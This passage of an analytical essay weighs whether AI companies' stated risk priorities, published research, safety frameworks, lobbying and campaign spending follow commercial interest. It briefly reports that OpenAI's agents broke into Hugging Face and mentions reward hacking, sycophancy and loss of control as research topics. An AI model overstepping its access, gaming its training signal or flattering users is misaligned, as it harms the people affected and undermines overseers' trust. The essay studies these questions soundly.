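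Safety specialists also dominate a survey that critics of the interest explanation might cite. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how far companies trying to build AGI should adopt 50 practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit them, and 51 responded. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating was 1.54 among people at those companies, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Of the three groups, company employees most strongly supported precautions that their employers would have to pay for.

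The result is weaker than it looks. The researchers' significance test treated the 2,285 ratings as independent observations, although they came from only 51 people, some of whom belonged to more than one sector. No single practice showed a significant difference between sectors. The researchers also chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the company employees in the sample were probably more committed to precautions than their colleagues. And they took some of the practices from what the companies already did or planned to do, which would make them easier for employees to endorse.

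### Why insiders and academics might disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about automating AI research, which some people expect to set off an "intelligence explosion" of ever faster progress. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics.

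Researchers' employers did seem to matter to their views on automated AI research. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. All seven company researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed the idea, but the academics had often given it little thought. One company researcher said leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them.

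They agreed more about the danger than about how fast AI would progress. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although those who were not very concerned were largely academics. The company researchers expected rapid progress but mostly took the danger seriously. If motivated reasoning had made them comfortable with their work, they should have expected rapid progress and dismissed the danger.

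The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide:

- Experience. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one argument for an imminent slowdown after another turn out to be false.
- Selection. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies.
- Money. Skeptics pointed out that companies answer to investors, which gives them a reason to overpromise.
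- Academic culture. One PhD student said that a researcher who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding.

The last explanation implies that academics have an interest in expressing doubt, whereas Vinsel had accused them of profiting from alarm. Reviewers may reward university researchers for skepticism, just as investors may reward companies for confidence. When researchers and companies disagree, the academic view isn't necessarily a neutral baseline for measuring the company's bias.

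With so few interviews, these explanations are hypotheses to test. The researchers invited 182 people, found some through personal contacts, and sought out contrarians. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude, an Anthropic model, helped assign interviewees' positions. The study's results contrast with those of the large panel, which found little difference between groups, most likely because the study looked specifically at people who build the most advanced models, while the panel's industry group was much broader. The four former company researchers had mixed views, and four people are too few to show whether leaving a company changes a person's beliefs.

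### Who answers surveys

People at AI companies seem unusually reluctant to take part in surveys. Of the 1,640 industry specialists on Murphy and colleagues' lists, 57 (3.5 percent) joined the panel, compared with 8.5 percent of computer scientists and 11 percent of policy specialists. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the people invited but 8 percent of those who responded. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people in industry were 61 percent as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of non-respondents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nine of the 272 specialists came from leading AI companies.

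The employees who do answer may not be typical. Those who are worried about AI may welcome the chance to say so, and those with confidentiality agreements may ignore the invitation. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14 percent of the people they invited. Giving those respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between the employees who volunteered and those who did not.

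An extreme case shows how much selection can matter. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organizers asked the audience a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had used. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' 5 percent. The wording and date also differed, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to come. Surveys of experts recruit more carefully, but if selection can produce a tenfold difference, a gap of a few percentage points between company employees and academics would be hard to interpret.

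### Employees and chief executives

Even a perfect survey of employees would measure their private beliefs, not the company's position. Executives, lawyers and policy staff decide which risks a company talks about, and they may not share the average engineer's views.

Executives of AI companies differ more from outside experts about the speed of progress than their employees do. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The average expert expected that, in 2030, only 23 percent of the panel would judge this scenario the best fit. Industry specialists on the panel did not clearly differ from the other experts, so the popular impression that people in AI companies expect superintelligence very soon may come more from their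 leaders than from their staff.

Forecasts about jobs show a similar contrast. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. The median AI company employee in their survey expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall only slightly, about as much as an aging population would cause anyway. The two predictions don't strictly conflict, because unemployed people who are looking for work still count as in the labor force. But an employee who expected upheaval on Amodei's scale would probably not also have forecast ordinary economic growth.

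The executives may still be right despite being further from the experts, since they may know more about unreleased models. But that distance makes their statements a poor guide to what their employees think. A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that many researchers at the leading companies worry mainly about superintelligence, but that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must therefore show investors growing revenue. That pressure falls mostly on executives. It could affect what they say in public or favor the promotion of people who already believe in rapid progress.

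The gap may be smaller at Anthropic, whose staff overwhelmingly expect Nobel-level discoveries within four years. Employees hear their leaders discuss such predictions, and many presumably joined because they found them convincing. The agreement of 1,334 colleagues is therefore weaker evidence that the chief executive is right than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

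## Whether companies study and test for different risks than outsiders

A company can employ people who worry about a risk and still give none of them time to work on it. Its published research and the tests it runs before releasing a model are better evidence of its priorities than its employees' opinions. If commercial interest guides this work, we would expect companies to work more than universities on misuse by outsiders and unreliable output, and less on persuasion, dependence on chatbots and the power of AI companies.

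### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers split credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, or about 2.3 academic papers for each corporate one.

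Safety research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. The study's definition of alignment includes making a model more helpful, so some of this safety research would also improve the companies' products. Research on bias was far more prominent at the universities.

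The researchers also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to eight topics that they consider high-risk once people are using a model. Papers on these topics made up 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'.

| Topic | Academic papers | Company papers | Academic papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
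| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Behavioral risks, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| *All generative AI papers* | *3,578* | *1,527* | *2.3* |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies and the universities both wrote little about the risks of models in use, so Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies "severely neglect" these risks is too strong as a comparison between the two. Most of the counts are so small that a few more or fewer papers would change the ratio. By a rough calculation, only medicine, misinformation and accuracy differ from the overall ratio by more than chance would usually produce.

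Accuracy fits the commercial explanation well, since customers will pay for it. Excluding accuracy lowers the share of companies' papers on high-risk topics to about 3 percent, compared with 5 percent for universities.

The companies' shortage of medical papers probably has little to do with avoiding risk. The search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and only 26 percent of the papers it found were about safety. Several of the six universities run hospitals and none of the companies does, which may be enough to explain the gap. Commercial interest would, if anything, encourage companies to publish medical research, because doing so benefits a company that hopes to sell to hospitals. The companies' nine medical papers also drew more citations than the universities' 53.

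By counts of research papers, companies fall furthest behind universities on misinformation, contrary to what the interest account predicts. The search terms were "spam", "phishing", "disinformation" and "misinformation", which mostly describe things that outsiders do with a model, and companies should be happy to study harms that other people are blamed for. They may report such abuse outside the research literature. Strauss and colleagues mention that Anthropic published an account of people using Claude to run networks of social media bots for political influence. They also complain that when companies do disclose risks, they write almost exclusively about malicious users and ignore harms from ordinary commercial use, which is what the interest account would predict.

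Companies' output on behavioral risks was close to the overall ratio, and their output on copyright was relatively high, even though nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of copyright infringement at the time. If companies simply avoided embarrassing subjects, they should have avoided these two most of all. But five papers on copyright are too few to prove anything, and the behavioral papers need a closer look because the search terms included "reward hacking". This is when a model finds a loophole in the way its trainers score it, which is a problem for developers at least as much as for users. Other company papers were less convenient, such as one in which Anthropic researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and found that training on people's preferences probably encourages it. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots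 or emotional relationships with them.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. Google DeepMind wrote 63 percent of the corporate papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 8 percent, so the totals are weak evidence about the two companies whose warnings attract the most attention. A company may also study a risk without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep its findings from competitors. Secrecy and neglect can both serve a company's interests, but a company that keeps its findings secret has still studied the risk.

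Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger. The second cause is a form of selection, and counting papers can't separate its effect from that of commercial incentives. The researchers also have their own interest in the question, since they work at the AI Disclosures Project and their main recommendation is that companies disclose more data.

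### Dependence and the loss of skills

Harm to users' minds is the clearest gap in AI safety research, both at companies and among academic computer scientists. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for discussion of two such harms, deskilling and addiction to AI systems. Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving the work to AI. They searched the technical reports and system cards of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. (A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and risk judgments.) The developers discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start and paid growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but they gave little space to harm from relying too much on AI.

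The researchers then searched the papers from the leading machine learning and language technology conferences. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, and ten dealt with cognitive or mental health. Across all four years, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They found a similar pattern at a conference on fairness and accountability that is open to critics of the industry.

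If companies neglected these harms only because heavy use brings in revenue, academics should have filled the gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five connected reasons why both groups set the same priorities, and admit that the list rests heavily on their own "perception":

- *Regulation.* Companies deal first with harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- *Commercial incentives.* Customers want a product they can trust and feel comfortable with, so companies work on false statements and offensive output.
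- *Tangibility.* A reader can spot a violent sentence at once, but nobody can see dependence in a single answer.
- *Easy progress.* Researchers need to publish, so they choose problems that have datasets and established tests.
- *Capture of academic research.* Companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent, so academics end up following their agenda.

Tangibility explains the most, because it applies to both companies and universities. It also largely explains the preference for easy progress. Computer scientists have good methods for scoring a model's answers but poor ones for tracking a person over several months. Similarly, the nuclear planners Eden describes had manuals for blast damage but none for fire damage.

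Universities kept working on bias while the companies' attention to it declined, so academics don't simply copy the industry. This counts against academic capture, which would make commercial interest the ultimate cause of the shared gap. The conferences are also a narrow sample of academia. Medical and psychological researchers have studied dependence and deskilling, and Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss their results at length. In one study, doctors who had grown used to AI assistance performed colonoscopies less well without it. A survey of more than 600 people linked reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking, although such surveys can't show which caused which. Doctors and psychologists already had ways to measure skill and dependence, which suggests that a discipline's tools matter more than its independence from AI companies.

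Some of the evidence on dependence and deskilling comes from AI companies themselves. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab to follow nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less with real people and depended on it more. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic and a colleague tested 52 inexperienced software engineers and found that those with an AI assistant understood the code less well and didn't work significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so this result goes against its interest. Two studies are too few to establish a research program, but they show that these companies allow some research on both risks.

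Outside specialists don't rank dependence near the top either. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed overreliance on AI 20th out of 24 risks by severity, though it came eighth when they chose their three greatest concerns. A company that gives dependence low priority is therefore roughly in line with expert opinion on its severity. Critics may still be right that the experts underrate it, since a scale of deaths and financial losses doesn't measure loneliness or lost skills well.

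### Which severe risks companies test for

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Frameworks show a company's priorities better than its research papers do, because crossing a threshold can delay a release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the threat models in twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

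To compare these with outside opinion, one needs a ranking of severe risks. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced one between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. They rated each risk's likely harm over five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm to society. This table sets their five most severe risks against the twelve frameworks:

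| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Frameworks that list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 22% | Nearly all |
| Competitive racing | 3.49 | 17% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21% | All |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18% | None |
| False information | 3.44 | 13% | None |

The top five scores are almost identical, so their order is not meaningful. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the list is a reasonable guide to what specialists outside the leading AI companies consider severe, since only nine of the experts worked at those companies.

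Companies and experts agree about misuse. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical weapons, eleven covered cyberattacks, and every framework covered at least one of the two. Six also covered AI that automates AI research. Companies were more divided about losing control of AI. Google DeepMind listed misalignment, and Naver and xAI listed loss of control, but Meta and the Emirati company G42 covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

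Companies' safety frameworks leave out false information because companies, though they work hard on accuracy, treat it as a matter of product quality rather than a possible catastrophe. The frameworks are meant to cover only some risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects.

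That defense doesn't work for racing and the concentration of power, which the experts thought more likely to end in catastrophe than false information. Their remedies would also cost AI companies the most. The interest account therefore predicted that companies would neglect these two risks, as the twelve frameworks do.

An organizational frame would produce the same omission, however, because a framework is a set of tests on a model, and no test of a model can show how much power its owner will gain or how much its release will hurry competitors. The experts themselves argue in their report that such problems belong to competition policy and labor protection, not to developers' safety teams. METR, a nonprofit rather than a company, introduced the idea of building a policy around tests in 2023. The idea suited METR because its work is testing models, so position may have shaped the nonprofit's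 threat model as well as the companies'.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, is more mixed. One of its four thresholds concerns AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, partly because this might rapidly upset "the global balance of power". Under the policy, developers who reach this threshold should be able to show that malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". A company trying to keep attention away from its own power would be unlikely to write this. But Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone. The clause also addresses insiders who misuse a model, but doesn't cover a company that becomes too powerful by selling many models.

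The policy discusses racing in the way the interest account predicted. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This fairly describes a collective action problem, but it places Anthropic among the responsible developers and attributes the danger to others. The policy doesn't discuss how much Anthropic's own releases push its rivals to hurry.

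None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks, although the 2025 version covered cyber operations and Anthropic's models had since found thousands of serious software flaws. This doesn't fit the interest account at all, which predicted that companies would stress misuse by criminals.

### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Persuasion helps to separate the effect of a company's interests from the effect of how easily a risk can be measured, because two companies facing the same problem treated it differently. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in an early version of its framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, by setting rules for its models' behavior, restricting their use in political campaigns and investigating influence operations.

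The company also published the criteria a risk must meet for the framework to track it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Harm that builds gradually and can be undone fails the last criterion, however many people it affects. A slow loss of skills would probably fail it, as would a chatbot that slightly shifts millions of users' opinions each month.

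A company can choose criteria that leave out what it would rather not test, so written criteria don't settle whether its motive was innocent. Two of OpenAI's three substitutes, the limits on campaigning and the search for influence operations, deal with people who use its models to manipulate others and do little about the model's own influence on the user. The interest account predicted this exception, because companies can discuss outsiders' propaganda without casting doubt on their own product.

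Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. To measure manipulation, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of two AI conditions or to a comparison group without AI, and then checked whether their attitudes and behavior had changed (Google DeepMind, 2026). Persuasion can therefore be tested, at least over a short period, so the difficulty of measuring it can't alone explain why OpenAI stopped tracking it.

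This is also hard to explain by organizational interest. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so on that account it should have been more reluctant than OpenAI to study how its products change people's minds. The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the threshold, in its section on misuse. Even for this risk, the main worry is what other people might do with the model. But the experiment would also reveal how persuasive the model is, and Google DeepMind didn't have to run it.

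### Whether regulation explains the choice of risks

Companies may test for some risks simply because the law requires it. This explains their long-standing attention to discrimination and illegal content, but they chose to focus on catastrophic misuse before lawmakers did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework for such risks in September 2023, eleven other companies followed, and the frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

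A list of risks that begins as a company's choice can become a legal standard. Companies would then test for weapons and cyberattacks because the law requires it, and an observer who looked only at the present rules would wrongly conclude that regulation had set their priorities. Lawmakers may have copied the list because it was sensible, because nobody else had written one in such detail, or both.

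China will provide a better test of whether regulation drives testing. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that in 2026 the Chinese government announced rules for humanlike AI services that include limits on usage time, reminders that the user is talking to a machine and assessments of mental risk, though the rules' exact scope is unclear. If regulation does drive testing, Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek should start to test for dependence before American companies do. If they don't, the difficulty of measuring dependence will look like the better explanation.

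### What companies outside the AI industry leave out

The silence about racing and concentrated power looks less suspicious in light of what companies that don't build AI publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read 539 public documents from 200 companies, including the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of the next 900. Several of the researchers had also run the Delphi study, so the team could check the documents for the same 24 risks.

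Of the 100 largest companies, 32 mentioned no AI risk. The others most often mentioned discrimination (41 companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35), and fraud (29). Four mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned racing or the concentration of power. The researchers found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it (the correlation was −0.16, with an uncertainty range of −0.54 to 0.28).

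A food company such as Nestlé has no commercial reason to hide the power of AI developers, and as a customer it might even gain by complaining about it. It most likely doesn't mention the subject because of what the documents are for. Many of them were annual reports, which describe what could hurt the company and have no natural place for harm to society at large. Companies did mention a risk more often when experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. The share that mentioned the risk was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of vulnerability.

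This weakens the case against AI companies but does not rule it out. Thirteen of the 100 companies were developers of general-purpose AI, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment. Developers know far more about misalignment than a food company, and the experts considered them most responsible for dealing with nearly all 24 risks. Yet Saeri and colleagues found no sign that companies were more likely to mention the risks for which experts held them responsible.

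OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because they weren't publicly listed. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that including them would change the results, since it does list rogue agents and the concentration of power in its industry as risks. By comparison, the established technology companies say very little about the dangers of advanced AI. That fits the earlier evidence that founders who set out to build powerful AI were unusually worried about it from the start, but not the theory that every company selling AI has the same reasons to speak or stay silent.

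### Harms that only companies can measure

Comparative advantage is the most innocent explanation for any difference between the risks that companies and outsiders study. People study what they have the skills and data to study, so university hospitals work on medicine and AI developers work on training models. This is a good explanation for much of what companies publish. But it also implies that companies should lead in studying harms that appear after release, because they have records of conversations and incidents that outsiders mostly lack.

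Companies don't lead universities in studying models in use. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing dealt substantively with such models, with a roughly even split between companies and universities. The estimate is rough because they used AI models to sort the papers, and many didn't fit clearly into either group. Still, companies have privileged access to the evidence, so they should have done noticeably more than academics, who lack it.

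Privacy is a legitimate reason for companies not to hand over their records, but a weaker reason not to study them. Anthropic's Clio tool analyzes conversations with Claude while protecting users' identities, though the version that Strauss and colleagues describe left out business customers. OpenAI helped economists study how people use ChatGPT. Chalkidis and Søgaard object that the economists counted cheap replacements for human contact and services as a benefit without considering how they might do harm. But OpenAI also took part in the MIT study of loneliness and dependence, so it has used its access to look for this harm at least once.

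Companies have mostly not turned such studies into thresholds. A study of dependence may briefly embarrass a company, but a rule against releasing a model that makes users too dependent could cost it months of sales. If commercial interest shapes these decisions, we would expect companies to allow research on inconvenient harms but keep those harms out of the tests that decide a release. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion and dependence fits this prediction. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is the main exception, though the company called it "exploratory" when introducing it.

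Racing would be an even better test, because a company could measure its own part in it without new science. The company knows how many days it tested each model, which tests it shortened and when its managers believed rivals would release theirs. If it published this information for several models in a row, outsiders, who can't reconstruct it themselves, could see whether the company tests less when a competitor is close. A company that publicly worries about racing but keeps this information secret couldn't plausibly blame the difficulty of measurement.

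## Whether companies favor the safeguards that suit them

A company's own staff can test a model and decide whether to release it, or a law can assign part of that work to an auditor, a court or a government agency. Armed services usually favored the remedies they provided themselves. If AI companies do the same, they are likely to support laws that require what they already do and oppose laws that let an outsider stop them.

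AI companies also have different businesses, so the theory should predict where they will disagree:

- Companies that sell closed models, which customers can use only through the company's servers, already test and monitor them. They should accept rules on testing and disclosure.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, should object most to being held responsible for what users do.
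- Chipmakers should care little about model testing and a lot about limits on exports.
- Cloud companies buy chips and rent them out, so export limits may even help them by leaving more chips to buy.

All of them should prefer one federal law to many state laws, especially if the federal law is weaker.

### Positions on the same laws

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, while Meta worried about liability for other people's use of its open models. Each argument suited the business of the company making it. In a December 2026 post, covered in China by 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei recalled that all the big companies hated the bill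 far more than they usually hate legislation. His account is further evidence against the idea that large companies seek strict rules to burden small rivals. Musk supported the bill although he ran xAI, so a company's business didn't determine its leader's position.

Anthropic's Amodei says he thought Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large company stayed neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative structures for it, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state attorney general's power to sue a company over poor precautions before a catastrophe had happened, and the amended bill no longer included that power. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which brought it closer to supporting the bill than its main rivals.

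Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic had published such a policy since 2023, so the law made its rivals do what it already did. According to Amodei, Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believes it played a key role in passing Illinois's law, which he calls the strongest in the country. If he is right, Anthropic has sought laws that require more than it was already doing, but this is his own account of the company's lobbying.

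Positions on export controls follow business interests most closely. Nvidia opposes tighter limits on selling chips to China. Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten or enforce those limits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Nvidia opposed it. Each company took the side that would benefit it. But Amodei also says he fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, and someone with that fear would support the same bills even without a business interest in them.

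### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal filings show how much a company spends on lobbying, but not which side of a bill it takes. The half-year figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the Nvidia comparison comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

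| Company | AI business | Position | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Qualified support for SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, wants tighter export controls | $3.53 million, January–June |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Opposed SB 1047, resists required approval before release | $2.22 million, January–June |
| Google | Closed models, cloud, its own chips | Opposed SB 1047 | About $6.5 million, January–June |
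| Microsoft | Cloud | Supported the GAIN AI Act | About $5 million, January–June |
| Meta | Advertising, and open-weight models in 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | $5.9 million, July–September |
| Nvidia | Chips | Opposes tighter export controls | Less than Anthropic, April–June |

These totals cover a company's federal lobbying on every issue, so they are a poor measure of its interest in AI safety. The changes from earlier years are more informative. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its.

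Campaign spending shows more clearly what companies want. Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its effort to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic backed the opposing network, Public First. The $20 million donation it announced in February was more than five times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the next half year's filings.

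The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who lost. As a state legislator, Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, which places duties on large developers much like those in SB 53. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act when it became law, so the company's statements alone would not have shown what people with a stake in it were paying for.

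Anthropic's spending is harder to explain by commercial interest, since the company paid to elect people who would regulate it. Some online critics quoted by 凤凰网 say Amodei wants strict rules to suppress open models that compete with his. The state laws give this little support, because an open-weight developer can publish a safety policy and report incidents as easily as a closed one can. The critics have a better case on export controls, because those hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, many of which release open models.

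### Clauses that let a company match a weaker rival

A company can also write rules for itself that loosen when they become burdensome to follow. In a GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organizations as of October 2025. At least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, based their assessment of a model's risk partly on a comparison with what was already available, possibly including rivals' models.

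OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's clause also applied if a rival was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but not to stay more protective than the rival.

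The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. Suppose a company's model refuses to help a terrorist with a biological weapon, and the terrorist switches to a rival's model that already gives the same help. The safeguard then costs the company money and annoys honest customers without protecting anyone. In the simplest case, the danger depends only on the least protected model.

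Williams and colleagues show that this works only if the terrorist knows that the weaker model exists, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using two poorly protected models instead of one. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The argument fails completely for accidents. Suppose a small company's chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of its 10 million users, while a large company's does so to one in a million of its billion users. Together, the two chatbots harm 1,100 people. If the large company relaxes its safeguards to match the small one's, the total rises to 10,100. Loss of control is similar, since each additional unsafe model adds to the risk.

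Even when each decision looks reasonable, several companies using such clauses can lower standards together. If three developers block 95, 90 and 80 percent of dangerous requests, and each follows OpenAI's rule of staying slightly above the weakest, the first two can fall to 81 percent. The third has nobody below it, so the decline should stop there. But a company can't see all of a rival's safeguards. If the third wrongly concludes that the first now blocks only 70 percent, it can drop to 71, and the other two can follow. A newcomer with no safeguards would have the same effect without anyone making a mistake. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They also describe a slower version in which each company accepts an increase in risk that is small by itself. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10 percent, it ends up 61 percent higher.

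A company that cared only about profit would want such a clause, because safeguards are expensive and competitors may not pay for them. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe might want one too, so that it could spend its money on safeguards that still work. The clause is therefore weak evidence of motive. The conditions are slightly better evidence, since a promise to announce the change exposes a company to criticism it could otherwise avoid. In both clauses, however, the company that would save money decides whether the conditions hold, as the interest account predicts. Williams and colleagues point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

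### The call to pace the frontier

A company's actions are evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to take them. If a worried company would take a step 80 percent of the time and a purely commercial one 60 percent of the time, someone who thought the two equally likely should be only 57 percent confident that the company is worried after seeing it take the step. Expensive actions usually distinguish the two better, but some actions are less expensive than they look.

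Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that AI companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

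Sincere concern and commercial interest could both lead a company near the front to make this proposal, so the proposal doesn't show which motive is behind it. A sincerely concerned company would want others to slow down too, because it would lose ground to competitors by slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, had already described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. A joint slowdown also helps a company near the front commercially, because it saves money and makes it harder for others to catch up. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

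Admitting evaluators is better evidence that a company will accept safeguards that don't suit it, because it lets people the company doesn't employ see its mistakes. The evidence would be stronger still if evaluators could halt a training run. In Amodei's plan they check, report and advise, but the company decides whether to stop.

### The collusion lawsuit

On the day the essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements"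 control its safety, so both sides claim to be protecting the public.

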